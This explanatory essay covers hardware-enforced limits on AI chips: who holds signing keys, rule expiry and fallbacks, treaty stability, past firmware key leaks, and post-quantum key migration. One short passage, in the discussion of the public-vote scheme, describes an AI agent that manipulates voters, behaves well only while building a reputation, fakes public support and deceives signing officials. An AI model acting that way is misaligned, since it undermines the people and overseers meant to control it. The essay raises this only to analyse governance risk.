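The remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend the current rules than to change them. Suppose there are five approvers, and a change needs all five signatures while an extension needs any three. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost, there is a 22.6% chance that the approvers cannot change the rules, but only a 0.12% chance that they cannot extend them and the chips lock. This also partly answers Ansari's question about a signatory who does not respond, because the others can keep the old rules in force.

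If a single approver could sign an extension, that approver could cheat. Say version 7 of the rules allows runs of 10^26 operations and, after an accident, all five approvers sign version 8, which allows only 10^25. One of them also secretly signs an extension of version 7 and uses it in its own data centres. The chips there accept the extension because they cannot detect that version 8 exists.

Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, which could be combined. The first is to require more signatures for an extension, so that a cheat needs accomplices. This brings back some of the original problem, because if there are only three approvers and two must sign an extension, two of them can refuse and make demands of the third.

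Another remedy is to have chips report which version they are running and prevent them from returning to an older one. An approver could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit while it was using them in a secret data centre. The remaining remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting documents. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. At a minimum, the device would have to generate the key itself, since an approver with another copy could sign anything elsewhere.

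The approvers could avoid expiry by asking owners to prove that they had installed the latest rules and punishing those who had not. But a state could then wait until its rivals had installed the stricter version, which they could not undo, and start a run that this version forbids before installing it on its own chips.

Some people might want to keep a veto that can stop everything. Aarne and Petrie note that AI development could endanger the whole world, so it may be fair to let it continue only while all the major parties consent. They think this would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for research, and hospitals and other critical services used separate chips that could not train new models. But a party could still use its veto to extract money or technology, even if it wasn't worried about safety.

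### Whether states would keep the agreement

No signing scheme can help if the states would rather break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model from game theory to ask when two rival powers would keep to it. Each can cooperate or secretly defect, and if one defects, the other finds out and a race to build the most powerful AI begins. The agreement is stable if:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

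The terms have the following meanings:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, measured against the value of keeping the agreement, which counts as 1. If U(W) is 2, a state values winning twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first side to defect wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

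Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The left side is therefore what a state can expect from defecting first.

Aarne and Petrie's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The agreement is then stable if P(W|D) is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would need almost a three-in-four chance of winning for defection to be worthwhile. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and even a small head start could be enough.

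The result therefore depends heavily on how much states want to win. If P(doom) is 10%, a state that values winning more than about 2.2 times as much as the agreement would defect even with a 50% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think a ratio of 1.5 is reasonable, but they acknowledge that it could be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. They base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. But states in the model act on the risk that their governments believe in, and governments may disagree with the researchers and with each other.

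Aarne and Petrie also make a mistake about very dangerous races. They write that the agreement is stable, whatever the defector's chance of winning, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). The correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W). The two thresholds are equal when U(W) is 2, but when U(W) is 4, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 75%, not 25%. This mistake does not affect their main example.

Some of the model's assumptions make agreements look more stable than they are. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, although the model assigns both outcomes a value of 0. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to 0.68.

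Fear that a rival will defect could do more damage, because the stability condition shows only that a state should not defect if it is sure the other side will cooperate. Suppose the first side to defect has a 70% chance of winning, which is below the threshold of 0.74. Defecting first is then worth 0.945 to a state, slightly less than the 1 it gets if both cooperate. But a state that cooperates while its rival defects gets only 0.405. If both defect at once and have equal chances, each gets 0.675. A state should therefore defect if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to defect is above about 17%. This means a false rumour could cause an agreement to collapse even if it satisfies the stability condition.

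A state that is already ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it in the main example. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. In this case, the concessions would have to make the agreement about 8% more valuable to the leader.

### Reports or binding rules

The model is also relevant to whether states need binding rules, which can be changed only with a shared key, or can rely on verification, in which the chips only report what they have done. Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable, even though binding rules sound more secure.

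Their reason is that, under verification, the side that has kept its promise can abandon the limit as soon as it discovers that its rival has cheated. The cheater gains only a small lead, so its chance of winning, P(W|D), stays close to 0.5 and defecting is worth about 0.68 in the main example. Under binding rules, a cheater who finds a way around the limit faces rivals whose chips still obey it. If this raises the cheater's chance of winning to 0.8, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement is no longer stable.

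A veto makes it harder to respond to cheating, because the honest states need the cheating state's signature to lift the limits on their own chips. They could let a smaller group suspend the limits after proof of cheating, but that group could then also suspend them over a false accusation.

The comparison mostly leaves out that binding rules make it harder to defect. Under verification, a government can defect at any time, perhaps after an election or during a crisis, whereas under binding rules it first has to break the devices or build chips without them. The other governments may notice in time if this takes years of physical tampering, but they may not if a software fault frees 100,000 chips in one night. Which kind of agreement is safer therefore depends largely on how secure the hardware is, and no finished flexHEG device exists to test.

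A verification agreement could also collapse suddenly, because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for dangerous work. Aarne and Petrie observe that this risk could deter defection, since it makes the race more dangerous. They concede that binding rules would be better if a few hours of forbidden computation could give one side a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

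States that are falling behind have another reason to prefer binding rules, because requiring their signature would give them a say over AI even after their military or economic power had declined. For the same reason, the leading state may prefer verification, which it can abandon.

The binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues propose are a compromise between the two. Owners lock their own chips for a fixed time. Two rival states could each commit for a year and promise to renew after six months. If one does not renew, the other has six months' warning before any chips are free. Neither holds a key to the other's chips, and an honest state never needs a cheating state's signature to unlock its own, though it may have to wait up to a year to respond. The states could take turns locking a few thousand chips at a time so that neither has to lock all of its chips first.

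### Companies, courts and the public

Companies could also hold keys. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to obtain a vote. A chipmaker could usefully confirm that an update works before it reaches 100,000 chips. But a government can often order a company in its territory to sign, so giving keys to the United States, Nvidia and Microsoft might give the US government control of all three signatures. Dividing a state's votes among several of its officials has the same weakness, because the state would have an incentive to make them vote together. AI developers also have a direct interest in loose limits for themselves and strict ones for their rivals.

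A court could hold a much narrower key that can only extend a licence for 30 days. A judge could use it to keep an owner's chips running while deciding whether the government was right to refuse to renew the licence, without waiting for the licensing office to obey an order. The judge would not need to understand the firmware and could not use the key to change the rules. A foreign owner would want an international court or arbitrator to hold such a key.

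Universities and human-rights groups are more independent of governments, but they have less money to protect a key from foreign spies. Suppose such a group joins the five states as a sixth key-holder, and its key has a 20% chance of theft and a 20% chance of loss. If three signatures are still enough, the chance of a forced change rises from 0.12% to about 0.5%. If four signatures are required instead, that chance falls to about 0.03%, but the chance of deadlock rises to 0.5%. Adding a weakly protected key can make a forced change less likely if the number of required signatures also rises.

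*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes giving the decision to the people whom an AI system affects. It presents a mathematical model for a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. Verified people receive a special currency and spend it either to keep the agent running or to stop it. For each side, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. This makes many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total.

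In their example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one opponent contributes 36. The supporters' total is (5 × 2)^2 = 100 and the opponent's is 6^2 = 36, so the agent may run even though the opponent contributed more. The result depends on knowing who is a real person. If the opponent could split the 36 units among nine false identities, the opposing total would be (9 × 2)^2 = 324.

If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the agent receives a signed licence for a certain amount of computation. A smaller margin is enough to renew it, so the agent does not keep stopping and starting. Greater support increases the allowance, but only up to a ceiling based on separate safety tests. Chandra and colleagues want a vote against the agent to lead to a pause and a review with due process, because few companies would accept the public being able to shut an agent down instantly.

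They think the scheme would suit a city's system for allocating electricity, where the community is easy to define and people can reverse most mistakes. They exclude weapons, general-purpose chatbots and anything that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. These conditions rule out using the scheme for the 10^26 limit, which is meant to prevent such harm and affects far more people than any list of voters could cover.

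Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governance authority. A regulator with the only key could ignore the vote, so they suggest that several representatives of the public might have to sign together, or that an independent escrow agent could hold the key.

They consider it an unsolved problem that the agent could manipulate the people who vote on it. It might behave well only while it was building a reputation, or fake public support. Dividing the key among states would not remove this danger, because a capable AI system could also deceive the officials who sign for those states, and there are far fewer officials than voters.

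## What happens when keys expire, leak or are abused

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one party to abuse the keys, but sooner or later a signature that a chip needs will not arrive. The key-holders may be arguing over the next rules, their servers may have failed, or the company that signs may have gone bankrupt. The designer has to decide in advance whether the chip then runs without limits, stops, or does only a minimum of permitted work.

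### Run freely, stop or fall back

Suppose a hospital runs a scan-reading AI model on one server with eight chips, and smugglers have 10,000 of the same chips in a country that is not allowed to buy them. Then the treaty behind the 10^26 limit collapses, and its members stop signing anything.

| Without a valid signature, chips... | Hospital | Smuggled cluster | After the treaty collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
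| Run freely | Service continues | Works normally | All limits end on the same day |
| Stop | Service fails | Useless | Every member's chips stop |
| Fall back to a minimum | Service continues if it fits within the minimum | Small jobs only | Routine work continues, large training runs stop |

If chips run freely without a signature, they can enforce only the limits that their owners want, because an owner who dislikes a limit can keep the chips offline until the rules expire.

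Stopping the chips is the only default that deals fully with the smugglers, but it is the worst default for everybody else. If the treaty collapsed, each member would have thousands of expensive chips that nobody was willing to restart, which would give it a strong reason to break the locks. A 30-day grace period would help the hospital, but it would also let the smugglers keep using their chips for those 30 days.

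A fallback is a reasonable compromise for limiting training. If the minimum lets a chip work only with the seven others in its server, the hospital's service carries on, while the smugglers are left with 1,250 separate servers, each of which would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations. But if a stolen model fits on one server, the smugglers can run 1,250 copies of it, because a minimum that lets the hospital run its model also lets them run theirs.

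Aarne and Petrie think a fallback would be very hard, technically, to build into early flexHEG devices, though designers might add it later. The first devices would therefore probably lock when their rules expired, and the hospital would depend on the signatures arriving on time.

### How long rules should last

In Aarne and Petrie's design, each update contains an expiry date, which a clock on the device tracks. They suggest a lifetime of perhaps one month for the first versions, so that key-holders can quickly replace faulty firmware. For the basic design, they mention three months as an example. Lifetimes might need to be shortened again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

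If researchers found a fault in the operation counter the day after an update came out, the key-holders might sign a corrected version within a week, and most owners would install it. An owner who wanted to exploit the fault could keep the old version until it expired. With 100,000 chips, he could do about 2.6 × 10^26 operations if the rules expired after one month, or 7.8 × 10^26 if they expired after three. One month is still long enough for two forbidden runs. To prevent even one, the rules would have to expire within about 12 days.

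The key-holders cannot shorten a lifetime after they have signed the update, so they have to choose it before they know about the fault.

Short lifetimes also make owners more dependent on the key-holders. Over five years, rules that expire monthly create 60 deadlines, and rules that expire every three months create 20. If the key-holders have an independent 1% chance of missing each deadline, they have a 45% chance of missing at least one with monthly rules and an 18% chance with three-monthly ones. Requiring fewer signatures for an extension would reduce both figures. The hospital also has to restart its chips to install each new version, and any new version can introduce a fault.

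The clock also becomes a target, because an owner who could stop it would keep his old rules forever, and an attacker who could move it forward would lock someone else's chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore list accurate timekeeping as a requirement for flexHEG.

### Promises that nobody can withdraw

Expiry forces owners to accept whatever the key-holders sign next. A designer can protect them by putting some promises beyond the key-holders' reach.

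One such promise is a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computation that no key-holder can revoke. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. Because a chip would always allow any computation below a certain size, nobody could use the rules to censor small models everywhere. The baseline would also weaken threats, because a state that lost a vote on new rules could let its old ones expire and still do the computation the baseline permits. Aarne and Petrie doubt, though, that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

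The risk is that small computations become dangerous. If the computation needed for a dangerous ability halved every year, it would fall to a baseline set 1,000 times lower in about ten years, and to one set 30 times lower in about five. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that any fixed threshold has this problem, but point out that older chips without flexHEG will cause it anyway. That reply is fair, but it will weaken as those chips wear out.

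Key-holders could also approve a particular program permanently. The hospital's chips would recognise the scan-reading program by its fingerprint and run it even if every other permission had lapsed. But the approval would cover that exact file, including its faults. If somebody found a way to make it load a different model, the chips would allow that too. A corrected program would have a new fingerprint and need a new signature, so the hospital might have to choose between keeping the faulty version, which was guaranteed to run, and relying on a safe one that others could withhold.

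A more ambitious protection is a rule that restricts future rules. A chip could easily reject any update that sets the limit below 10^25 operations, since it only has to compare two numbers. Aarne and Petrie's own example, that future rules should not advantage or disadvantage particular states, is far harder to enforce because no one knows how to write it in a form a chip can check.

Even the numerical rule could be evaded, because new firmware could leave the limit at 10^25 but make the chips run at a tenth of their speed. Firmware is a program, and there is no general method for working out everything an arbitrary program will do. Designers could keep the numbers in a separate file and let routine updates change only that file. But somebody would still need the power to correct the firmware itself, and that person could evade the rule.

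A ratchet, which only lets rules become looser, avoids some of this difficulty if updates are optional, because the chip does not have to evaluate them. But key-holders could not add a new type of control that the first version lacked. To soften this limit, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips with newer firmware could refuse to share advanced models with chips that cannot prove they have it too. Owners could still decline the update, but they would lose access to the newest models, which is the kind of pressure Schoen objected to on PCs.

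All these promises share a drawback, which is that nobody can fix a mistake in something that can't be revoked. Suppose the baseline allows jobs of up to 10^20 operations, but the engineers mistakenly give its permanent counter 64 bits instead of the 96 that Petrie and Aarne allow in their log. The counter returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which a fast chip performs in five hours. The counter therefore never reaches the limit, and the chip never blocks anything. This would be a small correction in ordinary firmware, but in a permanent baseline the fault would last as long as the chip. Optional updates have nearly the same problem, because owners can decline the repair.

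A designer could instead allow changes to the baseline if every key-holder signs them and the public gets a year's notice. Owners would have a weaker guarantee, because all the key-holders might agree to abuse this power, but the counter could be fixed. This seems the better choice for a rule meant to last more than a few years.

### What has happened to real keys

The computer industry has lost, leaked and replaced many firmware keys, mostly on PCs. Few of these keys restricted what owners could do with their machines, but they depended on the same kinds of companies and chips that hardware limits on AI would.

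#### A test key in shipping products

American Megatrends International (AMI), which writes firmware for PC makers, supplied a test platform key with its sample code. The platform key is the master key of a PC's secure boot. AMI expected its customers to replace the test key before selling anything, and the key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK", but many customers shipped it anyway. *PKfail* (2024), by Binarly, the firmware security company that discovered the problem, lists almost 900 affected devices. The oldest vulnerable firmware dates from 2012.

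The private half of one test key then became public, apparently because a contractor's employee had posted it online with some source code. The files were up from January to June 2023, according to a 2025 talk by Binarly's Alex Matrosov and Fabio Pagani, and anyone could copy the key during that time. AMI had created the key, and its customers were responsible for replacing it.

The owners bore the risk, and most had no reason to suspect their secure boot was unreliable. A talk at the security conference LABScon (2024) reported test keys in cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines as well. Manufacturers could repair the fault with a firmware update, because a PC keeps its platform key in rewritable memory. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, reported almost no new vulnerable firmware that year, but this does not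 show how many owners of older machines installed the repair.

#### A leaked key that nobody can replace

Intel Boot Guard checks a PC's firmware against a fingerprint that the PC maker has burned into fuses. In spring 2023 attackers broke into the Taiwanese hardware maker MSI and demanded $4 million. When MSI did not pay, they published stolen files that included private Boot Guard keys. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* reports 116 affected MSI products, while Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports 166.

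It is not entirely clear who was responsible for all the keys. Intel told the security publication Decipher that system manufacturers generate them, according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard, Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*. Binarly suspected that Intel might sometimes generate keys for manufacturers, because it had found one key from an earlier leak on both Intel and Supermicro machines. Either way, a leak at one company endangered other companies' customers, who had no dealings with the company where the leak occurred.

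Nobody can fully repair the affected machines, because the fuses are permanent. In 2025, Matrosov and Pagani were still using the case to explain why current devices remain vulnerable to a leak from years ago. Caliptra addresses this failure with a list of spare keys, which lets a chip stop accepting a leaked key and move to the next.

One expert told Dark Reading that the threat to MSI's customers was relatively low, because an attacker would need several steps to use the keys. That is plausible for a PC, where the attacker first has to get into someone else's machine. When hardware enforces a limit on AI, the person who wants to use a leaked key may be the machine's owner, who already has physical access to it. A similar leak would therefore do much more damage to a hardware-enforced limit than the MSI leak did to the company's customers.

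An attacker does not always need to steal a key. Matrosov and Pagani recount how Google researchers found that AMD had protected the internal code of several processor generations with an example key from a public NIST document.

#### A limit that its own maker removed

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a limit on AI, because the company used it to restrict what buyers could compute. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 graphics card would run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted miners to leave the cards for gamers. The card's driver, firmware and chip checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit.

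Within weeks, Nvidia published a test driver that left out the limit. Nobody had stolen its signing key. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and existing cards continued to accept it. The company changed the cards it made afterwards. Over the following year or so, miners found software that recovered first part and then all of the lost speed.

Some of the harm fell on gamers, whom the limit was supposed to help, although cards would have been scarce anyway. The repair worked only for new cards. In 2022 hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter, so a key-holder also has to expect blackmail. The stakes in the mining case were modest, and they disappeared when Ethereum stopped using mining that September. A limit on frontier training would attract much better-funded opponents.

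#### Certificates that reached their expiry date

Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates are an example of planned replacement. The first expired on 24 June 2026, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026), and the last on 19 October, according to Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026). PCs that had not received the 2023 replacements still started, but Maldonado explains in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) that they stopped getting fixes for their start-up software.

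Microsoft held the keys but could not complete the replacement of Secure Boot certificates alone. In July it blocked the update on some PCs because the update was failing on certain devices. Collins (2026), in *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, adds that some older PCs may be unable to install the new certificate if their manufacturers no longer provide updates. Those PCs would still work, but their protection would gradually weaken.

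Letting PCs keep running after their certificates expired was a sensible default for secure boot, which mainly protects the owner. Locking them would have disabled working machines because of a missed update. A limit meant to bind the owner can't use the same default, because the owner would skip the update. Anyone who wants expiry to enforce such a limit has to accept that some honest owners will be locked out of their chips through no fault of their own.

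A second replacement, due in 2027, carries a different risk. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) explains that PCs use another set of certificates to recognise genuine Windows Update servers, which expire on 17 May and 19 June. Ordinary monthly updates will prepare most PCs. PCs that miss the change could lose security fixes, according to Pogorelec's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026), and would then have to get the repair some other way. An AI chip has the same weakness if it receives new keys only in messages signed with the old ones.

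Cancelling a signature can also go wrong when several bodies keep separate lists of what to reject. In July 2024 Microsoft blocked some start-up programs that attackers could use to bypass secure boot. The UEFI Forum, an industry group, did not add the change to its own list, which other systems relied on. According to Matrosov and Pagani, machines that used the Forum's list stayed exposed to a publicly known bypass for about six months. Treaty members that each kept their own list of cancelled keys could easily make the same mistake.

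### When the mathematics fails

A key can also become worthless while its holder still has it secure, if the cryptography it depends on has a weakness. In their December 2026 statement about weaknesses in deployed cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, rather than in several years. These methods use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

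Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results Anthropic had reported by then. It urged organisations to speed up the move to those standards, starting with their most critical systems.

No official body has said that a chip's signature scheme is broken. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's advice that elliptic-curve schemes with 256-bit keys, which are widely used on the internet, are probably weaker than people thought. In the same advice, the NSA accepts RSA with keys of about 3,000 bits, the length Nvidia uses for its recent firmware, as a temporary choice. Valsorda thinks RSA might serve as a stopgap but should not delay the move to post-quantum signatures.

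Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this might mean that an attack is possible but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. If that were ever true of a chip's signature scheme, it would not be very reassuring, because those few might include the states that a treaty is meant to bind. A single forged update could remove the limits from every chip that trusted the same key.

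#### Moving a chip to a new scheme

Adding a post-quantum key does not help if the chip still accepts the old one, since an attacker will forge whichever signature is easier. Valsorda points out more generally that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key is still trusted. A chip that requires both signatures is much safer, because an attacker has to break both schemes.

A designer could use this to build a replacement path:

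1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores two public keys for each key-holder, for schemes based on different mathematics, along with the code that checks them.
2. The chip accepts an update only if the required key-holders have signed it under both schemes.
3. If one scheme weakens, the key-holders sign an order to retire it, and the chip burns a fuse so that it never relies on that scheme again.
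4. The key-holders use the remaining scheme to sign new checking code and new keys, which the chip loads into updatable memory.

A chip that supports only one signature scheme has to switch to a new one before anyone can forge signatures under the old one. Once forgery is possible, the chip cannot distinguish a genuine replacement order from a forged one, so an attacker could install his own key and shut out the real key-holders.

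If one of a chip's two signature schemes is broken, everything depends on the other, because nobody can add code to the chip's read-only memory. A newer scheme is not always safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era. No production system used HAWK, so the attack did no harm, but a manufacturer that had chosen it as the only backup would have had a weak one. A third scheme would help, but it would add more code that has to be right the first time.

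In September 2026, Altera began selling FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can rearrange, with post-quantum secure boot. Ivezic (2026), in *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs*, calls them the first general-purpose family to have it in the root of trust. According to Stevens (2026), in *Post-quantum cryptography*, Dell executives have warned that roots of trust must change before attackers can forge firmware signatures. PC firmware was further behind in October 2025, when Matrosov and Pagani knew of only a few proofs of concept and expected a full update to take years.

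AI chips will probably take years as well, even though the two AI companies plan to move their own systems within months. Epoch AI research cited by Petrie and Aarne suggests that an old generation of chips remains useful for the most advanced AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one arrives. Even if every new chip from January 2027 had a replacement path, the older ones would still matter until sometime between late 2029 and late 2030. Chips with the off-switch's public key permanently wired into their circuits could not change at all.

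#### Who controls the replacement

Whoever can install new public keys can also choose new key-holders. Suppose a chip accepts rule changes signed by any three of five states, but its manufacturer alone can sign a replacement key in an emergency. The manufacturer could replace all five states' keys with its own and then change any rule. Replacing keys should therefore require at least as many signatures as changing the list of signers.

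Retiring a weak scheme is less dangerous because it gives nobody new powers, so fewer signatures might be enough. But the chip would have to block the retirement of its last working scheme, or those few signers could make the chip impossible to update.

An owner who wants to escape the limit has a reason to refuse the new signature scheme and wait until somebody can forge the old signatures. Expiring rules would keep him from waiting long, because his chips would lock or fall back to the baseline. But expiry protects the limit only while the chips can tell a genuine extension from a forged one. If a treaty has collapsed and nobody signs the move to a new scheme, the locked chips will keep trusting the old keys, and anyone who can forge those signatures will be able to unlock them.
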